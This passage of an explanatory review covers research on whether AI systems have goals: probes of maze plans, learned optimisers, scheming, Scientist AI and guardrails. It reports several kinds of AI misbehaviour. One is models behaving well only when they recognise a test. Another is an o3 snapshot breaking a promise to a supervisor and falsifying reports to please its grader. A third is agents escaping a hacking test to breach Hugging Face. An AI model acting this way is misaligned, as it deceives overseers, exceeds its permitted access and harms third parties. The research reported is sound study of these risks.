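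Arghal and colleagues looked for such workings by training probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from a model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes a text. Their first probe took activations from just before the model began to reason, along with the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square held a wall, open floor, the goal or the agent. They ran the probe on every square to produce a map.

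The map was right for about 70% of squares. The probe nearly always labelled the true goal square as the goal, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its best single guess for the position of the agent or the goal was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. The probe placed walls less accurately. A simpler, linear probe got 39% of squares right in the setting where the first probe got 76%, which suggests that the network stores the information in a form that is hard to extract.

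These maps help separate ability from willingness. A model that makes a wrong move may be representing the maze incorrectly, or it may not be heading for the goal. Arghal and colleagues found that the model's moves were optimal on the decoded maps 83% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% on average were right on the decoded map. They infer that many mistakes came from an imprecise representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because two of the four possible moves on an open grid are often equally good.

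Another probe tried to read the model's next ten moves all at once:

| Moves predicted correctly in a row | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |
| 7 | 3.8% | Lower | 0.006% |

After reasoning, the next move could be predicted more accurately from the activations, and later moves less accurately. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the network's activity from representing the layout of the maze to representing the immediate choice. A larger probe did not predict better than a medium-sized one, which is evidence that the probe was decoding a plan rather than solving the maze itself. But random guessing is easy to beat over several moves, and even a probe that had only learned that paths tend to continue in straight lines would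 do it.

Arghal and colleagues also changed the activations to match a maze with the agent or the goal in a different place. This affected the model's moves only when they changed every layer at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. The evidence is therefore weaker than in the Othello experiment. GPT-OSS-20B contains information about the maze and its own coming moves, but nobody has yet shown that it uses this information in the form the probes read.

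Even a sharp map would mostly show what information the model has. The prompt had already given the goal's location, and a system that wasn't trying to reach that square could represent it just as well.

### Missing cheese and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Their main example is a mouse searching a grid for cheese. They first consider a grid with no cheese, where nothing the mouse does brings it closer to its goal, so a determined search looks the same as aimless wandering. They acknowledge in a footnote that MEG gives 0 in this case, but object that it gives 0 for every other behaviour as well.

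This is less damaging than it sounds if MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness. When a system searches for cheese that isn't there, the amount of cheese it obtains provides no such evidence, but the places it searches might provide plenty. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* warns that a low score may only mean that the experimenter chose the wrong variables.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the capability-adjusted score could in theory deal with cases like this one, but it only partly does. If there is no cheese, a mouse that uses all its abilities does no better than a random one, so the score is 0/0, which at least shows that the task can't test the mouse. The adjustment works much better for the problem it was designed for, in which a mouse wants the cheese but can't reach it.

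A more difficult objection is that one can describe a goal in more or less detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese today, or to stop being hungry, and these goals produce the same behaviour in an ordinary maze. In the windy grid, an agent built to reach any of four squares looked just like one that wanted only the nearest. Everitt and colleagues avoid the question by writing the goal into the prompt. They can measure how hard a model tries to build a tall tower, but they can't tell whether it wants to build a tall tower, follow instructions or win the user's approval. Changing the situation helps, as it did with Kenton's mouse. If we take away the nearest square and the agent heads for the next one, the narrow description was wrong. Each test rules out some candidate goals, but there are always finer distinctions left to test.

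Probes don't settle what a model's goal is either. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that has learned to search for something yellow, and so finds cheese without having any concept of it. If researchers could read its mind perfectly, they would find "yellow" and would still have to decide whether its goal was cheese. Finding "yellow" may be the most useful result for a safety team, because the team could then predict that the mouse will also chase lemons.

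Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because very different weights can serve the same goal. The result is a good reason not to look for goals in raw weights, though sorting points into two groups is barely a goal. It has less bearing on Arghal's probes, which use the activity of one network while it runs.

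Their last objection concerns several agents. If two mice in the grid each watch the other while deciding where to go, the causal graph contains a loop, and the calculation behind MEG doesn't allow loops. Even if neither mouse can see a choice that the other is still making, when they compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on how it expects the other to behave. A mouse that sees the other walk away from the cheese has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

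Neither newer method answers this. Everitt and Arghal each studied one model in an environment with no other agents. With a second agent present, the best result a model could achieve would depend on what that agent did, so researchers would have to assume how it behaves before they could calculate the capability-adjusted score. This gap matters because companies increasingly deploy AI agents in teams.

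Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as tools if users state the assumptions behind them and keep to suitable settings. They regard a score as describing how well a particular way of modelling a system fits that system, much as Abel and colleagues regard agency as relative to a frame.

### What researchers could read from models in 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, announced that it now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had long aimed to understand networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

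The change happened partly because models reveal less in their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a plan never appears in the text, people can find it only in the activations.

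Nanda and colleagues report that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers subtracted from its activations a pattern that represented awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. This is stronger evidence than most probes provide, because the researchers changed the model's behaviour instead of only reading a signal. The same problem could affect any score based on behaviour, including scores for goal-directedness.

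Other methods translate activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain information about what the network was computing. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. Lindsey's team already builds monitors on tools of this kind, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

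Researchers can also detect some kinds of misbehaviour directly. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a reward in a way that developers did not intend). Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had hidden in the models.

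These methods usually find a belief, an act or a planted behaviour. Whoever planted a behaviour can check whether the auditor has found it, but there is no known answer to check against for goals that a model picks up by accident in ordinary training. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) lists questions that researchers would ideally like to put to an automated assistant, including whether a model has an objective that "it wouldn't admit to if asked directly". The assistant was still a plan in July 2026.

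### From block towers to long-term goals

The risk argument concerns goals that persist across tasks and are large enough to make gaining power worth the effort. Everitt and Arghal measured how well models pursue a goal they had just been given, in tasks that mostly end within about a hundred steps. Those scores help show whether a model could carry through a long plan, but they provide almost no information about whether it has one.

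*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves a theorem about agents that can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. Such an agent's goal-directedness score for tomorrow, under whichever utility function fits best, is at least as high as its score for next week. If researchers could show that such an agent was not steering tomorrow's world at all, they could rule out that it was steering next week's. But a high score for tomorrow would not show that the agent was steering next week's world, because it may have no goals beyond tomorrow.

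Short tests may be unable, even in principle, to distinguish a far-sighted agent from a short-sighted one. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* notes that the two may differ internally by a single number, the discount factor γ, which makes a reward *t* steps away worth γ^*t* as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away is worth 0.003% of its immediate value, and with γ = 0.999 it is worth 90%. But in a maze with one goal and nothing else to gain, both agents take the shortest route, so their moves and scores would be identical.

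Of these experiments, the one with the useless key comes closest to the goals that worry people, because the pull towards the key came from training and not from the prompt. Researchers could use the same design with something more relevant, such as passwords or computing power. They could give an agent access to these, make sure that taking them doesn't help with its task, and count how often it takes them anyway.

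## Does AI become agentic when nobody designs it to?

Forecasts of AI risk depend on where agency comes from, and an experiment that gives a model a goal and measures how well the model pursues it doesn't show this. People who expect advanced AI to be agentic may mean that developers will build agents on purpose, that training will give models goals nobody chose, or that capability itself brings agency. Readers can easily mistake evidence for one of these claims as support for another.

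| Claim | What would confirm it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will build agents on purpose | Companies train and sell systems that pursue goals through long tasks | Products that are agents only in their advertising |
| Training produces goals nobody chose | A model reliably pursues something that neither its developers nor its user asked for, including in new conditions | One strange action, which could be a mistake |
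| Capability itself brings agency | Models that developers train only to predict or answer begin to steer events as they become more capable | Agency in models that developers trained to act |

### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI need not be an agent. He called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services. A service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Developing a new service also consists of bounded tasks, such as proposing a design, training a model and testing it. Once AI systems can do all of these, people can get a service for almost any new job by asking for one. Together, the services could do whatever a superintelligent agent could do, though none of them would need goals for the world at large.

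Drexler also explained how AI could improve quickly without an agent that wants to improve itself. One service helps engineers build a better design tool, and the tool helps them build a better service. He doubted that stronger optimisation would widen a system's aims, because training a translation system harder should make it concentrate more on translation.

He expected that people could assemble agents from services. His argument therefore counts against the claim that AI becomes agentic as it becomes more capable, but hardly at all against the claim that developers will build agents on purpose.

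Developers have strong commercial reasons to build agentic AI. Ngo argues that a system that aims to help its users understand the world could be much more useful than one that only answers their questions accurately, because it could find ways of helping that nobody had trained it to use. This advantage grows with the breadth of the job. Bounded services also need someone to divide up the work, check each result and pass it on, which is slow if a human does it.

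The record since 2019 supports Ngo on this point. Levine reports that the time horizon of AI systems on software tasks has doubled roughly every seven months since then, and faster recently. He gives a horizon of sixteen hours for May 2026, which would reach about 32 hours by December if it doubled in seven months. The time horizon measures ability rather than goals, but companies have to work deliberately to get a model to complete a sixteen-hour project. Developers also train such models mainly by reinforcement learning, which gives the models an explicit objective. This evidence settles the claim that developers will build agents on purpose, for goals within a task. It also supports Carlsmith's premise about incentives, although an agent that carries out a user's project need not have any aims that outlast the project.

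Part of Drexler's picture has proved accurate too, since companies often divide a project among several models with bounded jobs. But Ngo sees no reason why all the traits of an agent must be in one neural network. If developers train models mainly to cooperate, the group may pursue a goal even though no member is very agentic. If the models also compete during training, the group may be less unified.

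### Would a more intelligent system become an agent anyway?

Ngo thinks agency is a set of abilities that training has to select for, and that intelligence alone will not produce it. He compares a highly capable question-answering system to the human visual system, which does very sophisticated processing but has few goals of its own. He also appeals to Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills people find hardest are often the easiest for machines, and vice versa. Scientific reasoning may be easier to build than desires, which evolution ingrained much more deeply in human thinking. Understanding the world and changing it seem to belong together because our ancestors survived by doing both.

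Ngo also gives the opposing case. Humans may have become generally intelligent because they had to achieve goals in an open-ended environment, and AI may need similar training. In a complex simulated world, systems that consider the distant effects of their actions will usually do better than those that don't, and competition would increase the pressure to do so. If only this kind of training produces general intelligence, then generally intelligent AI will also be agentic.

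But then capability and agency would come together because of the training method. To show that capability itself brings agency, researchers would have to increase capability without rewarding action. The closest they can get is to compare increasingly large language models trained only to predict text. Even this doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because human writing is full of people pursuing goals, and a model that predicts their words well may imitate them.

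Whether capability itself brings agency remains an open question. The leading models of 2026 cannot settle it, because their developers trained them to complete tasks. Shah's twitching robot shows that knowledge without goals is conceivable, and Richens's theorems show that competent goal pursuit requires a world model, not that a world model leads to goal pursuit. The question matters most to people who hope to build very capable AI without goals, because their plan fails if capability does bring agency.

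### Learned optimisers

Between deliberate design and spontaneous agency lies the possibility that developers reward good results and get a model with an objective of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues published in 2019, gave this idea its standard form. They call a system an optimiser if it meets two conditions:

1. It searches internally through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies.
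2. It looks for the ones that score high on an objective function, which the system represents explicitly.

A learned optimiser is an optimiser that a training process has produced. The training process is usually an optimiser too, since it adjusts the numbers in a neural network to raise the network's score on the developers' objective. Because training selects models by their behaviour, it may favour a model whose objective differs from the developers' but leads to the same behaviour in training. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception.

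Training might favour internal search because a search procedure can handle situations that no stored rule covers. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose training can supply *P* bits of optimisation in total and the system will meet *N* kinds of situation. Training spends *x* bits on improving the system's own search, which yields *f*(*x*) bits in every situation, and divides the rest evenly among rules for particular situations. The system then has

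(*P* − *x*)/*N* + *f*(*x*)

bits of optimisation in each. Let *P* be 100 and, purely for illustration, let *f*(*x*) be √*x*. With 2 kinds of situation, the best choice is to spend 1 bit on search. With 10 it is 25 bits, and with 20 or more it is all 100. The more varied the training, the less a special rule is worth.

Other pressures work against learned search. Search takes time, so a developer who penalises slow answers encourages rules of thumb. Learning a search procedure also helps a model less if its designers have already supplied one, as they do in many game-playing programs.

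Critics consider the word "explicitly" the definition's weak point. A programmer can point to the lines of code that score a position in a chess engine, but Ngo asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. If it represents nothing explicitly, humans do not meet the definition, although they are the best-known example of learned optimisation in the paper that proposed the definition. If anything a researcher can decode from a network counts as explicitly represented, the condition becomes too easy to meet, because a probe can decode information that the network never uses. Ngo also objects that the definition covers both gradient descent, which improves a network by small local steps, and human planners, who can compare very different courses of action before taking any of them.

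Networks can learn something like planning without a built-in planner. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) studied simple recurrent networks that had to explore, remember patches of food and survive in computer-generated arenas. The networks learned structured exploration and what the researchers call implicit planning, similar to the behaviour of foraging insects and rodents. The researchers needed tools from neuroscience to find this planning. The study is good evidence that planning can appear without anyone designing it, but poor evidence that a goal can appear without anyone choosing it, because the networks planned in order to forage, which was their task.

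### Clean and messy goals

Hubinger's definition suggests a machine whose objective somebody could replace without changing the rest. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness. A clean system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine, consisting of a world model and means-end reasoning, that pursues whatever is in the slot. In a system with messy goal-directedness, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations trigger. Nobody can neatly separate such a system's goals from its beliefs or capabilities. Carlsmith treats the distinction as a spectrum and admits that he isn't fully clear about it.

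Carlsmith puts humans somewhere between clean and messy. People can often do an unfamiliar task fairly well on the first try once it's described to them, but the same person may walk past a jar of cookies and take one without deciding to. Messiness also has advantages. A bond trader with good instincts often does better than one who reasons through every trade, though those instincts may fail in another market. A system with limited time and experience won't always gain from becoming cleaner, so Carlsmith expects AI at or somewhat above human level to remain messy to some extent.

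The distinction matters for scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Carlsmith imagines two equally able workers on a factory farm, one who loves the work and one who loves animals and wants the wages for animal charities. The animal lover will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. If AI is messy in this way, a schemer could perform worse than a model that cares about its task, although people often assume the two would perform equally well because both would apply the same engine. Training also could not install a hidden goal by a small adjustment. Scheming itself seems to need a fairly clean system, since the model's good behaviour has to depend on a calculation about future power.

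A messy system can still be dangerous, as human history shows, but talk of "the model's goal" is less reliable when the system is messy. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing models in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations that particular contexts activate and that influence what the model does. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. This description suits a messy system better than a single utility function does, but a long list of patterns is harder to turn into a forecast.

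If models become cleaner as they improve, their mistakes should increasingly look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Alexander Hägele and colleagues tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They divided a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, the part that changes, and calculated

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has an incoherence of 0, and one that answers 6 and 14 equally often has an incoherence of 1. Both have a mean squared error of 16. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, and in several settings the larger models were more incoherent.

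So there is no simple trend towards coherent error. But a small bias can still cause most of the error in a long project. Suppose that each of 100 decisions has a bias of 1 unit in the same wrong direction and an independent random error of 4 units either way. Incoherence is 16/17, or 94%, for each decision. Over the project, the biases add up to 100 units, while the random errors partly cancel and typically come to about 40.

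### Do models learn to please their graders?

Of the goals a model might acquire without anyone choosing them, researchers have studied reward itself most closely. Levine notes that models often do not learn to pursue what their training rewarded. In a well-known case, a program rewarded for collecting a coin at the end of a video game level learned to run to the right, and it ignored the coin when researchers moved it.

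Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for models that do aim at reward. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores its work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model behave identically, so the researchers gave models false beliefs that separated the two:

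1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and another authority prefers the opposite style. The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

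If a style becomes more common when the grader supposedly prefers it, the model is siding with the grader. The second authority is essential because, in early trials that mentioned only one, models inferred that everyone else would want the same thing. A model that used the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please its users.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame their training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

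They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They made 36 retrained copies of each snapshot and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, later snapshots had a stronger tendency to side with the grader, while preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later snapshots were simply better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on short Python problems but mixed on some longer tasks.

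Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it then needed the tool to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

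In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late snapshot could keep a promise, but whether it did depended largely on what it predicted would score well. The model's decisions about whether to falsify a report followed the same pattern.

This is the strongest evidence so far that training can produce a disposition nobody chose. OpenAI was training for capability, and sensitivity to the grader grew as a by-product. The researchers also changed the belief and saw the behaviour change, which is more informative than only scoring behaviour. But their definition deliberately leaves open whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also measured the disposition only in certain kinds of tasks, and the snapshots they tested were not finished products.

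More advanced models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

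Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. vigji (2026) tried the method on it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the increase. This was a course project on one model, so it is weak evidence about o3, but it is some evidence against reward-seeking being inevitable.

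### More varied training

The variety of the training tasks may help to explain such differences. *Physics of RL* offers a toy model in which the expected reward in one training environment is

*R* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *l*,

where *p* is the probability that the model reasons about how to get reward, *s* is its average reward when it does, and *l* is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. If *s* is greater than *l*, training raises *p*. Suppose that thinking about reward carries over from one environment to another but local skills do not. Every new environment then strengthens the same habit, while practice at one game improves play only at that game. With enough environments, reward-seeking wins even if it was very rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more environments it needs.

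The conclusion depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward gives an early advantage and that it transfers well. Arithmetic also transfers well, and a habit of doing what the user meant might too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test arguments like the toy model's. The o3 experiment can't show whether variety favours reward-seeking, because its snapshots differ in how much training they had, not in how varied it was. A direct test would train copies of one model on, say, 10 and 1,000 environments with equal computation, and compare how sensitive they are to the grader.

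Broad transfer can also help developers. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits improved its models' alignment more generally. If so, variety in training affects how widely a disposition spreads, and what developers reward affects which disposition spreads.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the attack began in a test of hacking ability that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the outside world, and for which it had relaxed some of its models' usual restrictions. An agent left the test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Levine adds that hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site from another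 AI agent, not from any human.

The incident shows that systems built as agents can pursue a goal through many steps in the real world. It is less clear whether anyone chose the goal. OpenAI wanted its models to attempt hacking, so the skill and the general aim were deliberate, but it did not want them to attack another company, and no person assigned that target.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, cite OpenAI's report on the incident as a case of reward hacking with real-world consequences. On that reading, the agents resembled the late o3 snapshot, which broke its promise when it believed that finishing the task would score well. They need not have had any lasting wish to break into other companies' systems, because aiming for a good result on one test was enough once they could reach the internet and pass that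 aim on to one another.

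## How would a clearer account of agency change the choice of safety strategy?

Agents like those that broke into Hugging Face exist because companies chose to build them. Researchers do not yet know whether the most capable AI has to be agentic, or whether it would seek power if it were. In *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, Corin Katzke combines the possible answers into four scenarios and suggests a strategy for each.

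| | Advanced agents seek power by default | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced AI is agentic by default** | Do not build it | Treat AI systems as collaborators, and consider whether they deserve moral concern |
| **It is not** | Do not build agents, and prepare defences against any that somebody else builds | Treat AI systems as tools, and concentrate on misuse and other dangers |

Katzke calls these strategies speculative, but they show why the answers matter. If AI seeks power, people who treat it as a collaborator might permanently hand over control, while refusing to build AI that is only a tool would needlessly give up its benefits.

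A ban on agents is also hard to maintain, because a single developer can break it. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of building a dangerous agent, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Katzke therefore wants the defences ready early, perhaps built from the bounded AI services that Drexler described.

Katzke also raises a problem about where to stop. Being more rational helps with almost any goal, so an agent that can examine and change its own reasoning may make itself more rational. If it starts doing this before it is rational enough to seek power, developers who wait for signs of power-seeking will stop too late. The agent would need both the technical means to improve itself and the freedom to use them, so restricting either would give developers more leeway in when to stop.

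### What would an answer be worth?

Suppose a government has to choose between tool-like AI and delay. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the expected harm from tool-like AI is 5 if agency is optional, but 40 if agency arises anyway and nobody has prepared for it. The expected harm from delay is 20 in both cases.

| | Agency is optional | Agency arises anyway | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
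| Build tool-like AI | 5 | 40 | 22.5 |
| Delay | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Find out first, then choose | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |

Without more information, the government should delay, for a loss of 20. If it could first learn whether agency is optional, it would build if so and delay if not, and the expected loss would fall to 12.5. The government should therefore give up no more than the difference, 7.5, to find out.

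An imperfect answer is worth less. If a research programme is right 80% of the time, an answer of "optional" lowers the expected loss from building to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12. After the other answer, the government delays, with a loss of 20. The average loss is therefore 16, and the programme is worth 4. A programme that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing, because the expected loss from building would still be 20.75 after an answer of "optional", so the government would delay whatever the answer.

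Information has value here only because it could change the decision. If the loss from delay were 4, the government should delay whatever the truth was, and if the loss were 50, it should build regardless. People who are convinced that one strategy is best in every scenario have no practical reason to pay for research on agency, however confused the concept is.

### Scientist AI

If capability does not require agency, developers could build a system that understands the world but has no goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has worked out the most detailed plan for such a system, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls Scientist AI.

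The plan divides agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when nothing in the evidence favours either. An image classifier that gives double weight to one category has such a preference, while one designed only to give accurate probabilities does not. Bengio and his co-authors argue that an AI needs all three pillars to cause the loss of control they fear. Removing one should therefore be enough, but they restrict two for extra safety. Scientist AI keeps its intelligence but has no goals and can only give probabilities.

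It has two main parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses these theories to answer questions. The weight of a theory depends on how simple it is and how well it explains the data:

P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−*L*) × P(data | theory),

where *L* is the length of the theory in bits. A theory with 10 extra bits starts with 1/1,024 of the weight, which the plan uses as an argument that theories containing hidden goals would lose to simpler ones. But this penalty applies to the theories, and it does not by itself exclude a hidden goal in the neural network that approximates the calculation.

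The inference machine averages over all plausible theories instead of picking one. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one predicts a 10% chance that a new chemical process will explode and the other predicts no chance. Ordinary training might settle on the second theory. Scientist AI should report 5%, which is enough to make a cautious operator stop.

Scientist AI also has to learn from human writing without adopting its writers' goals. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, gives the example of a job applicant who says "I agree with you". The applicant may mean it, or may just want the job. A language model learns to produce such sentences. Scientist AI would instead record as a fact that the applicant said this, and separately estimate the probability that the applicant agrees. Bengio compares today's models to actors and his proposed system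 to a psychologist, who tries to explain people without imitating them. He acknowledged in the same talk that it is "not obvious" that anyone can build such a system.

### The safety argument of 2026

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the plan into a formal argument. Its central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which never rewards the Predictor, the part of the system that answers questions, for the effects of its answers. A forecaster rewarded for being right after people have read its forecasts could learn to make those people more predictable. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, so it gets no reward for influencing anyone. It can still predict the effects of its own answers, just as it predicts anything else.

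The argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, such as a long series of false assurances that a dangerous plan is safe. Bengio and colleagues sort possible Predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. They prove that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*,

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

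These two values are invented, and the argument depends on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because few of the possible patterns of error fit together into a harmful plan. They expect *C* to be small because training gives no reward for such a plan. The claim about *C* is more doubtful. If a learned optimiser inside the network produced all the errors, they would no longer be independent, and training might favour that optimiser because it also helps with prediction. The theorem covers this case only by assuming that *C* stays within bounds.

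Consequence-invariance may also be harder to maintain in a company than in a proof. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to choose between versions of the Predictor based on how well those versions perform after release. A company that drops the versions its customers dislike would be making that kind of choice, even if its training code followed every rule.

LawZero is the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) stresses that the case rests on assumptions and covers only the danger that the Predictor develops hidden goals. The case doesn't cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor.

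The engineering is at an earlier stage than the theory. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step separating claims from facts must achieve, but do not give a finished algorithm for it. LawZero announced a donation of computing power from the chipmaker NVIDIA in July 2026, for training and testing core components at scale, and up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany in September 2026. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

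### How easily does a predictor become an agent?

Anyone with a good predictor can build an agent around it. Suppose that somebody wants to get a website back online and writes a short program that does the following:

1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each one is to restore the site.
3. Take the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the next question and start again.

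The whole system pursues a goal even though the predictor still has none. This agrees with Richens and Everitt's finding that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any goal over the same variables. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the same loop and acknowledges that users might create it on purpose or by accident.

The proposed guardrail uses a separate copy of the predictor to estimate the chance of serious harm before the program acts, and blocks the action if that chance is too high. The 2026 version compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, so it would not block an urgent repair just because the power station was already in danger. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch while the Predictor forecasts its effects. It treats Scientist AI as one of several layers,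 alongside independent checks and operational controls.

One clear advantage of this arrangement over an ordinary AI agent is that the goal is written in code people can read, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour or search for it in a network. But a readable goal can still be a bad one, and a program that searches through many actions will tend to find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail misses one harmful action in 500, and the program tries 1,000 different harmful actions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 86%. The 2025 plan therefore requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, and the guardrail must then keep up with the fastest developers.

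The first guardrails may not have the properties that the safety argument assumes. The 2025 plan proposed adapting an existing language model in the short term, and such a model has already learned to imitate people. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that fits onto existing models. Such a tool could be useful, but testing would have to show that it is reliable, because the theorem is about a Predictor trained differently.

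Even without a program around it, a predictor can influence events through people. Suppose a trusted forecaster is about to publish a bank's chance of failing. If the forecast is 90%, customers will withdraw their money and the bank will fail. If it is 5%, the bank will probably survive. Both forecasts could be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to publish, and whoever chooses between them also chooses whether the bank is likely to survive. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the surrounding code, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a search procedure that always arrives at one standard answer, leaving no discretion about which to pick. The proposal would also let a guardrail defer a decision when the range of possible harm is too wide.

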